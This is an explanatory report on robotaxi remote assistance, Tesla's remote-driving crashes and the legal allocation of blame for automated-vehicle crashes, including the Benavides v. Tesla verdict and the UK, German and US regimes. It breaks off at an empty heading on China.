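A company could assign one person to watch each car continuously and brake it remotely. That person would be doing a safety operator's job with a worse view and a slower brake than someone sitting in the car.

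### What the seven companies told Markey

| Company | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | One-way latency | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not given | Advise |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | Advise, or approve the car's plan |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Advise, or approve the car's plan |
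| Nuro | US | US | 200 ms | Advise |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Not given | Advise, nudge the car, or drive it at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Advise; creep at 2 mph with a tool not used outside training |
| Zoox | US | US | Worst case 333 ms | Advise |

Waymo was the only company to give Markey a staffing figure. It had about 70 assistants on duty for more than 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo's fleet had grown by about half by November 2026, so the ratio may have changed.

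These figures rule out the suspicion that people are secretly driving Waymo's cars. The fleet covers more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. At an average speed of 20 mph, about 1,200 cars would be moving at any moment, far too many for 70 people to drive.

How often the assistants help is unknown because all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Waymo said the number of requests has little bearing on how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most of their questions on their own. May Mobility said companies measure remote help differently, so comparisons could mislead. Both points are reasonable, but the companies could still publish how many requests a person answered and how they define a request. Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. This suggests its cars have become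 better at passing obstacles, but they may not ask for help less often overall.

Aurora's remote operators work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Operators who answer separate questions are probably less prone to the fading attention seen in vigilance experiments than those who watch an uneventful screen for hours, but they can still give wrong answers when tired.

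Markey objects most strongly to Waymo's use of staff abroad who have no US licence. He argues that a foreign driving test may not cover local rules, and that using these staff creates security and privacy risks. Waymo says it teaches its Philippine assistants US road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to a team in the US. The best-documented case of bad advice involved an assistant in Michigan, not one abroad.

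### When the advice is wrong

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided road in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

According to the NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past a school bus with its stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop, and there was no crash.

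The companies had all assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. A car can do this fairly well when the advice is a path, because its sensors can detect a cyclist or a wall in the way. In Austin, however, the Waymo car needed a remote operator to supply a fact that its software was uncertain about, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Staying where it was would have been safer. Waymo could require a second person to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, though this would cause some needless waiting.

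Senator Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection meant the assistant saw an outdated picture. A foreign licence is an unlikely explanation given the assistant's location, since Waymo described only its overseas staff as holding one. A delay of around 150 milliseconds also seems an unlikely cause, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant was wrong. If assistants often get this question about buses that are not loading, the low-prevalence effect may have made this assistant less inclined to say yes.

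Remote assistance is not the main issue in Waymo's trouble with school buses. On 10 December 2025, the company told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software after earlier incidents. The NTSB is also investigating a case from 14 January and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, one from 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates that Waymo's record on school-bus violations is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. A precise comparison would require knowing how many stopped school buses each group encountered.

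### Tesla's five crashes under remote driving

| Date and place | What happened before the crash | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The monitor aboard asked for help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
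| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a lorry and an SUV | The parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | The operator was driving through an alley | A dumpster | About 1 mph |

The Houston crash was the first that Tesla formally coded as involving a remote operator, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. The total still stood at five in late November, according to Motorhead (2026) in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla. Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, as expected for companies whose staff do not drive the cars.

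Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out successful takeovers. Five crashes would be an alarming 5% of 100 takeovers but only 0.05% of 10,000, and Tesla has not published how many times its operators have driven cars remotely.

The crashes show that people make mistakes with this equipment even at walking speed. Latency could have contributed to the two faster ones, since a car at 9 mph covers a metre in 250 milliseconds. At 1 mph it covers only 11 centimetres, so a poor view of the car's surroundings seems a more likely explanation for hitting a dumpster or a hidden stump. The three crashes since May all happened at 2 mph or less, perhaps because operators have become more careful or just because the spaces were tighter.

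Tesla's speed limit keeps the damage from these mistakes small. The three most recent crashes caused no more than property damage, and the car had no passengers in either of the August crashes. In the rest of Tesla's robotaxi record, the software was driving, at higher speeds, and remote operators cannot interrupt it.

### When many cars ask at once

An average staffing ratio is a poor guide to how well remote assistance will work when a power cut, a flood or a street festival makes hundreds of cars request help at the same time.

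In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but some of them requested confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. Waymo said that the surge in requests had delayed its answers and that waiting cars had added to the congestion. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) names power-outage malfunctions and traffic jams on 4 July as reasons for public scrutiny of self-driving cars in the city.

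Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 3,000 cars and 70 remote assistants. If each car sends one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the assistants receive 50 questions a minute, which keeps an average of 25 of them busy. A car rarely has to wait for a free assistant.

In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, a power cut disables the traffic lights in a city where 600 of them operate. Each of those 600 cars reaches a dead signal after every two minutes of driving and requests confirmation from a remote assistant. If an assistant were always free, the 600 cars would send 240 requests a minute and the other 2,400 would send 40. Handling all 280 would take 140 assistants.

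The 70 assistants can answer only 140 questions a minute. If 40 of those answers go to other cities, 100 are left for the 600 cars in the blackout, so each car gets an answer every six minutes. It spends two of those minutes driving and four stopped at a junction. At any moment, about 400 of the 600 cars are blocking the road.

Doubling the number of remote assistants would solve the problem, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Having the cars ask fewer questions is cheaper. If they asked at only one in four dead traffic signals, the whole fleet would send about 110 questions a minute, which 70 assistants could answer without keeping the cars waiting long.

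Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Waymo moves work automatically if one of its centres has an outage, but that doesn't increase the total number of assistants. Its ratio of one to 43 may overstate how many assistants are available for difficult requests, because only those certified for a task can do it.

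Stopping is usually the safe choice for a car's passengers, but a stationary car can hold up a fire engine. If hundreds of cars stop, they can endanger other people.

### Proposed rules and the companies' case against them

Lawmakers want rules for remote staff and for the disruption that stationary cars cause. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill with reporting requirements and standards for remote staff's location, qualifications and connection latency. Markey also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. In his letter to the agency, Markey (2026) accepts that remote staff are an important safeguard but warns that they can introduce new risks without proper oversight.

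Senator Markey had already introduced the AV Safety Data Act in January. It would require companies to report the miles their automated vehicles drive, their unplanned stoppages and certain injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Those reports could show how often a fleet gets stuck, even if companies kept the number of requests for remote help secret.

Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco area, introduced a separate bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The bill's supporters say it would set national standards to stop automated vehicles from getting in the way of emergency operations.

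In Washington DC, a revised bill from November 2026 would let the city's taxi regulator limit remote operators' hours, set the ratio of operators to vehicles and require operators to hold a driving licence. It would also cap each company's fleet at 200 vehicles, according to Rogers (2026) in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*. Germany's law already provides for a technical supervisor of driverless vehicles, and Britain plans to license the companies that operate them.

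The companies replied to Markey before he announced his bill, but their replies include arguments against much of it. They mainly argue that advising a car is not driving it. If the software remains in control and can reject a suggestion, they see little reason to apply the latency limits a remote driver would need. Zoox says its cars would not act on outdated guidance that conflicted with what they detected. Companies also regard request rates, operating procedures and staffing ratios as trade secrets. Waymo cites an audit by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, which found that Waymo's remote assistance followed the industry's voluntary guidance.

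The argument about latency is convincing for cars that have stopped and are waiting for advice. It does not apply to Tesla's remote driving, where a standard for latency and lost connections would make sense. The argument for secrecy is weaker. The Austin case showed that a car can act on a wrong answer, so the software's ability to refuse advice is not a complete safeguard.

A fixed staffing ratio would be simple to enforce, but it could be wasteful on a quiet night and still fail in a blackout. A regulator could instead set a maximum waiting time and make each company show, in a simulated citywide power cut, that its staff and software can meet it.

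Regulators would also need to know how often the answers are wrong. At the invented rate of 50 questions a minute, assistants would answer 72,000 a day. If they got one in 10,000 wrong, they would make about seven mistakes a day. Many would be harmless, such as a needless detour, but some could send a car past a stopped school bus.

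## How have courts divided blame between driver and manufacturer?

US civil juries can blame both a driver and a carmaker for the same crash. In 2025 a Miami jury found a Tesla driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash on Autopilot, and awarded $243 million in damages against the company. Prosecutors have been much less willing to pursue companies, and in the two best-known criminal cases about automated driving they charged only the person behind the wheel.

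### The legal terms

| Term | Meaning | How it can apply to a supervised car |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Taking less care than a reasonable person would | A supervising driver searches for a phone as the car nears a junction |
| Design defect | A design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the factory built it correctly | The system keeps running on roads it cannot handle |
| Failure to warn | Giving no adequate warning of a danger that users would not find obvious | The manual leaves out a type of obstacle the car ignores |
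| Comparative fault | Dividing responsibility into shares that add up to 100% | The jury blames the driver for looking away and the carmaker for making that too easy |
| Punitive damages | Money on top of compensation, to punish and deter | The carmaker knows that drivers misuse the system and recklessly lets it continue |
| Criminal negligence | Carelessness so extreme that the state can punish it as a crime | A safety operator watches a television show during a test drive |

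More serious accusations require stronger proof. To win compensation, an injured person must show that their claim is more likely true than not. Florida requires "clear and convincing" evidence for punitive damages, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Florida courts use two tests for a design defect, and neither requires proof that the company was careless. Under the consumer-expectations test, a car is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that the car was not reasonably safe without it. Under both tests, the jury must consider the state of the art when the company made the car, not at the time of the crash or the trial.

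### The Key Largo crash

George McGee crashed his Tesla Model S on 25 April 2019 while driving on Autopilot along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the agreed and disputed facts. Autopilot limits the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph (100 km/h). About a minute before the crash, the car displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator, but the car continued to steer itself.

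McGee dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The road ahead ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. It hit the side of the Tahoe and pushed it into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo suffered severe injuries.

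McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." A driver watching the road could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, about 11 seconds before reaching it at that speed.

He accepted that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, and that noticing stop signs and red lights was his job. But he also thought that if there was a parked car in the way, the Tesla "would stop and not hit it". A driver can easily rely on the car to avoid obstacles while knowing that it ignores signs.

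In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattentive driving. He often got round a lockout by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had been locked out once and was one chime away from another lockout. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his access to Autopilot.

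### Three alleged defects

Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. The case that went to trial, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerned the car's design and warnings. Tesla (2025) responded in a motion after the verdict.

| What the plaintiffs wanted the car to have | Their reason | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which restricts a feature to suitable roads | The manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on Card Sound Road | Of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only the hands-free Cadillac CT6 had geofencing |
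| A camera to monitor the driver | Checking for hands on the wheel did not keep McGee's eyes on the road | Only four models had such a camera, and McGee had his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds |
| Alerts and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane | The car had detected the Tahoe | No car in 2019 did this, and McGee was pressing the accelerator |

Tesla had the stronger argument about braking. It said the software that detected the Tahoe was running in a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not control the car. Tesla also tested top-rated 2019 cars and found that none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, had never firmly concluded that the emergency braking should have come on. Braking for objects outside the lane would also have caused more false alarms, the problem that led Ford to make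 its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at high speed.

The case for better driver monitoring was stronger. Tesla argued that by holding the wheel, McGee had told the system he was in control, but he was looking at the floor at the time. A camera could have detected that, although an alert might not have made him look up in time. He could also cancel a lockout at the roadside within moments, so the penalty for inattention was weak.

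Tesla argued that geofencing Autopilot, or restricting it to mapped roads, would have added little safety because the system followed lane markings instead of a map. But the car already treated Card Sound Road differently from a highway by applying the 45 mph limit there. Tesla could presumably have used the same information to prevent Autopilot from running on that road.

The plaintiffs also had to show that a defect had contributed to the crash, which Tesla blamed on McGee alone. Drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign, and people look for dropped phones in ordinary cars too. Mary Cummings, another of the plaintiffs' experts, thought McGee had relied on the car to make up for his inattention, but conceded that nobody could know for certain what he would have done without Autopilot. The law did not require certainty, however, and someone who has to steer will probably hesitate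 to look at the floor for several seconds, because the car could leave its lane.

The dispute over warnings was closer. Tesla told drivers in its manual to stay fully attentive, and the car displayed a reminder each time they switched on automatic steering. But Tesla had also stated in a promotional video that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, and he did not think public statements by Elon Musk had influenced his decision to buy the car. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Most had evidently understood the warnings, but 7% of drivers in a fleet of a million cars would be 70,000 people.

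### How the award reached $243 million

On 1 August 2025, the jury returned the first US verdict holding Tesla liable for a death linked to Autopilot, according to the law firm WSHB. The jury valued the total harm at $129 million and divided responsibility between McGee and Tesla.

| | Jury's valuation | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
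| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total payable by Tesla | | $242.6 million |

McGee's 67% share of the compensation came to about $86 million, but Tesla does not have to pay it. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The punitive damages were a penalty for Tesla's own conduct, so the jury did not divide them.

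Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* calls the punitive award perhaps the most significant part of the verdict. Jurors had heard about other Autopilot crashes, Tesla's exaggerated descriptions of the system and allegations that it had deleted data from McGee's car. Tesla argued that this distracted the jury from the crash. It also noted that the jury valued Angulo's injuries at $70 million, although the plaintiffs had asked for $54 million.

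Judge Beth Bloom criticised both sides' conduct. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the court called the plaintiffs "misleading" and "manipulative" for taking statements out of context. On the missing data, Tesla's motion notes that the court had earlier rejected a claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. But Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations. Tesla had denied to the plaintiffs that some of the data from the crash existed, but an outside researcher managed to retrieve it.

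Tesla asked Judge Bloom to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. Bloom refused all three requests in a ruling published on 20 February 2026. The judge held that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

### The appeal

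Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). Business groups and state officials were still filing briefs in July 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that a carmaker has no duty to add features that were not standard at the time and that ordinary buyers did not expect. The plaintiffs claimed that Tesla's car needed geofencing and a driver-facing camera because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. The Chamber says that, on this reasoning, Tesla could have reduced its legal risk by leaving out driver assistance altogether, and that other companies may now do so. The brief also warns that juries judge an old design by features they have since got used to.

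But Autopilot helps create the danger that the extra features are meant to reduce, since a driver in an ordinary car has no software to rely on. If a company sells a system that tempts people to stop watching the road, it is reasonable to expect the company to guard against that, even if its competitors do not. American law has long recognised that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. In the 1932 case of the tug *T.J. Hooper*, a federal court held a tug company liable for sailing without working radios, although few other companies had fitted them.

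Hindsight is also less of a problem here than the Chamber suggests. The NTSB had recommended both safeguards to Tesla and five other carmakers in 2017, two years before the crash. The Cadillac shows that geofencing was already possible in 2019, even if Tesla is right that a hands-free system needed it more.

The warning about lost innovation depends on systems like Autopilot saving lives. Automatic emergency braking prevents crashes, but IIHS found no additional reduction from partial automation in its comparison of older Nissans and BMWs. If verdicts discourage companies from selling automatic steering without good driver monitoring, the loss in safety may be small.

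Tesla's case against the punitive damages looks stronger. Florida allows them only for conduct about as reckless as manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that this standard fits badly with a design-defect trial, where a jury can find a company liable without finding it at fault. It adds that Tesla had followed industry standards and kept improving its safeguards, and that the jury put most of the blame on the driver.

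Tesla can also cite a recent Florida precedent, *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a state appeals court refused to allow a claim for punitive damages over Autopilot after the 2019 Delray Beach crash. The court reasoned that the system was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Federal courts normally follow such rulings when they apply state law, so the plaintiffs need to show that the evidence against Tesla was stronger this time. McGee's 23 lockouts may help them, since Tesla's system had repeatedly detected his misuse.

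Even if the Eleventh Circuit allows punitive damages, it could reduce them. Florida limits them to three times the compensation. Bloom tripled the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters would triple only Tesla's $42.6 million share, which would reduce the punitive damages to $127.7 million and the total to about $170 million. The Chamber gives the example of a company that is 1% to blame for $1 million of harm. Under Bloom's reading, it would owe $10,000 in compensation but could also owe $3 million in punitive damages.

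Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in a case like this to the amount of its share of the compensation, which would bring its total to about $85 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to cancel the verdict or at least apply Florida's lower cap, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The article also reports that a Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for driver assistance stalled in a senate committee in March 2026.

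### Tesla's earlier win and later settlements

Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in California in October 2023. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the driver had been drinking and the jury decided that Tesla bore no blame. Jurors weigh comparative fault only after finding the product defective, so this jury never had to divide responsibility between Tesla and the driver.

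In the Key Largo case, the driver, McGee, was sober, and the woman who died had been standing beside a parked car. Jurors could blame McGee heavily and still want Tesla to compensate the victims. They also had evidence of how easily he had got round the lockouts, which made it harder to conclude that Tesla could not have foreseen his behaviour.

The argument that the driver alone was in control would be much stronger for a fatal crash in Texas than for McGee's. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Model 3 crashed into a house there and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. McGee had pressed his by no more than 20%, and both sides agreed that Autopilot had stayed at least partly on until shortly before his crash.

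Most lawsuits never reach a jury. Before the Benavides trial, Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of what the jury awarded (Fortune, 2025). It settled at least four other cases between the verdict and February 2026 (Electrek, 2026).

In June 2026 Tesla settled another case, about a pedestrian's death that involved Full Self-Driving, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). By early September it had also settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died after his Model S hit a fire engine at about 70 mph on a California motorway in 2023. The crash seriously injured his brother, who was a passenger.

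The judge in the Mendoza case dismissed a claim that Tesla concealed information but let the family pursue a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation. According to 凤凰网, the judge considered the name "Autopilot" misleading in itself and was willing to allow Musk's public promises as evidence. A trial could therefore have covered what Tesla told customers as well as how it designed the car, but the case ended in a confidential settlement.

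Tesla may settle because it expects to lose, or because a public trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won. So we can't tell from the settlements how often a jury would have found Autopilot defective. The trials are also a poor guide to typical cases, because they happen only when the two sides can't agree on a settlement amount.

### The criminal cases

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator in Uber's fatal Tempe crash, was originally charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job", to keep her eyes on the road.

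Her lawyers disputed what had distracted her. They said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, she was still not watching the road, but her job may have been part of the reason. They also argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had sent her out without a second employee.

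Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. It is usually easier to prove a crime against one person whose conduct was caught on video than against a company, where many people may have contributed to a bad decision. Uber had a business or engineering reason for each of its decisions about staffing, braking and monitoring, and a prosecutor would have had to prove that those decisions were criminal and not merely unwise.

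The other case followed a crash in Gardena, near Los Angeles, in December 2019. Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a motorway on Autopilot, ran a red light and hit a Honda, killing two people. Prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with vehicular manslaughter, in what was believed to be the first felony case against someone driving a partially automated car. They did not charge Tesla. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023, and a judge later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution.

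In 2024 Pennsylvania authorities also charged the driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash with homicide by driving under the influence. Automation is a weaker excuse in such a case, since driving drunk is a crime whether or not software is steering. Britain's planned legal immunity for users of self-driving cars would not have covered any of these drivers either, because they were all supposed to be watching the road.

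### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control.

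The criminal cases fit the thesis's claim about who gets the blame. Vasquez and Aziz Riad were convicted, while the companies that designed and supplied the systems were not. The Benavides verdict fits less well because, although the jury blamed the driver more than Tesla, it ordered Tesla to pay far more than its share of the compensation.

The idea that the human had little control is harder to apply to McGee and Vasquez. Both had working brakes and enough time to use them, and they could have prevented the crashes by watching the road, as they knew they were supposed to.

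The natural reply to Elish is that a driver who has read the warnings and looks away anyway is at fault, and McGee himself more or less agreed. But that doesn't show that only the driver is at fault. A company that supplies automation to thousands of people can predict that some will stop watching, and it decides beforehand where the system will run, how it checks attention and what happens after a driver has been locked out 23 times.

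The thesis fits best when the human has done nearly everything the manufacturer asked, like the drivers in the experiments by Victor and colleagues who hit an obstacle they were watching. On a public road, the car's camera would clearly show that such a driver had been paying attention, and the driver would have no good explanation for not braking. A jury might well find that harder to forgive than a moment's distraction, even though the automation had helped cause the delay.

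Comparative fault can also protect a manufacturer when the driver is the victim. If McGee had been the only person hurt, with $10 million in damages, and the jury had divided the blame the same way, he could have collected 33%, or $3.3 million, in a few states. In most states he would have received nothing, because he was mostly to blame. As Marquette University Law School points out, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, so many families could prove that the car was defective and still get no compensation.

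## Who is responsible in law while the system is driving?

Legal responsibility depends on the country and the level of automation. In Britain, once its self-driving law is fully in force, a company will be responsible for how a self-driving car drives, and the person in the driver's seat will be immune from prosecution for it. Germany still treats that person as the driver, and makes the car's keeper liable even if nobody was careless. In the United States, state law and juries decide. All three countries treat the person supervising a partially automated car as its driver.

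British and German statutes are meant to settle in advance much of what the Miami jury in the Benavides case decided six years after the crash.

### Britain: a company answers for the driving

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene. A Level 2 car or a robotaxi that depends on a safety operator fails this test however well it drives, because a person has to supervise it.

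Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for making sure the car keeps passing the test. If the car runs a red light, the government can order the entity to fix the problem, compensate other road users or pay a fine. The government can also suspend the car's authorisation. An entity that gives the government false safety information, or withholds information it has to provide, commits a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the false or missing information hid a danger that later killed or seriously injured someone.

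Some authorised cars will need a "user-in-charge", who sits where they can take control but isn't driving. This person commits no offence because of how the car drives itself, so they can't be prosecuted if it speeds. They must still be licensed, sober and awake. According to the UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, they may watch the car's built-in screen but not use a mobile phone. They lose the immunity if they tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

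The car can end the arrangement by issuing a "transition demand", the British term for a takeover request. The demand must be noticeable to users, including those with disabilities, and must give them enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely during that time. When the time runs out, it must give another alert and deal safely with a user who hasn't responded. The user's immunity normally ends at that point, even if they still haven't touched the wheel.

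Other cars will have no user-in-charge, and everyone inside will be a passenger. A licensed operator will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Using a car on the road with neither a driver nor a licensed operator will be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

A separate law, the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, requires the insurer to compensate anyone injured in a crash that a self-driving car caused, or partly caused, while driving itself. The legal scholar James Goudkamp explains that the insurer's liability is strict, so the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was legally at fault.

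This British law also lets an injured user-in-charge claim from the insurer, although the payment may be reduced for their own carelessness. They get nothing if the crash was entirely due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. In most US states, an injured driver gets nothing if they are mostly to blame.

### What is in force in Britain

Nobody in Britain can yet claim the new immunity, because the government cannot authorise any car under the 2024 Act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The statement will require self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the government planned to submit the statement in 2027. Under its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation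 Programme*, the UK government aims to put the whole Act into effect that year.

Some parts of the UK regime have started early. Companies have been able to apply for permits to run automated passenger services since May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). From 7 January 2027, companies may not use terms such as "self-driving", "autonomous" or "driverless" to market a car to the British public unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. Tesla could not then advertise its supervised system in Britain as Full Self-Driving. A separate offence covers other marketing that misleads people into thinking a car can drive itself.

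### Germany: keeper, manufacturer and technical supervisor

Under German law, a car's keeper is liable for injuries that the car causes on the road, whether or not anyone was at fault, except in cases of force majeure. The keeper is the person or company that runs the car and pays for it, usually its owner. The driver is also liable unless they can show that they were not at fault. Compulsory insurance covers both, and a victim can claim directly from the insurer.

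Germany added rules for Level 3 in 2017 without changing this structure. Whoever switches on the system remains the driver even while it steers, according to the text of the rules published by Haufe, a legal publisher. The driver may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay. According to a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, the driver must take over when the system signals them to, and also when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using it no longer exist.

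A 2021 law allows Level 4 vehicles in approved areas and divides the driver's remaining duties among three parties.

| Party | Main duties for a Level 4 vehicle |
|---|---|
| Keeper | Maintain the vehicle, arrange technical supervision, insure the vehicle and its supervisor |
| Manufacturer | Assess the risks, secure the electronics and radio link against attack, provide a manual and training |
| Technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres the vehicle suggests when it is stuck, switch off the automation if necessary, contact passengers |

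The statute on Gesetze im Internet, the government's legal website, requires the technical supervisor to be a natural person. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly, and the role is similar to a remote assistant's. Supervisors can be liable for their own mistakes, such as approving a dangerous manoeuvre, so the vehicle's keeper has to insure them.

These duties suit a bus company better than a family. The government's bill, published by the Bundestag, assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of such vehicles in the foreseeable future.

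### The United States: federal vehicles, state drivers

In the US, NHTSA regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the driver. Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, but not how well an automated system drives. States decide who needs a licence, who gets a traffic ticket, how much insurance a car needs and who can sue after a crash. A carmaker that meets every federal standard can still lose a lawsuit under state law.

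US states differ on who counts as the operator under traffic law while an automated driving system is switched on. In Florida, it is the system itself. In Texas, it is the system's owner. In California, it is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever switched the system on.

Under California's definition, police had nobody to ticket when a robotaxi made an illegal turn. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets an officer send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the manufacturer must pass on to the state's motor vehicle department. The notice carries no fine, but the department can use it as grounds to investigate the company or restrict its permit. Restricting the permit is a much stronger penalty than a traffic ticket because it can keep a whole fleet off certain roads.

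Congress has considered several bills on automated driving. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to prepare safety cases and limit the states' power to regulate how automated systems perform. It would also let each manufacturer sell up to 90,000 vehicles a year that are exempt from some federal standards; the current limit is 2,500. The Stay in Your Lane Act would require manufacturers to define each system's operating domain and keep the system from running outside it. Both bills mainly regulate vehicles, so state law would probably still determine who pays after most crashes.

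### China: pilots and advertising rules

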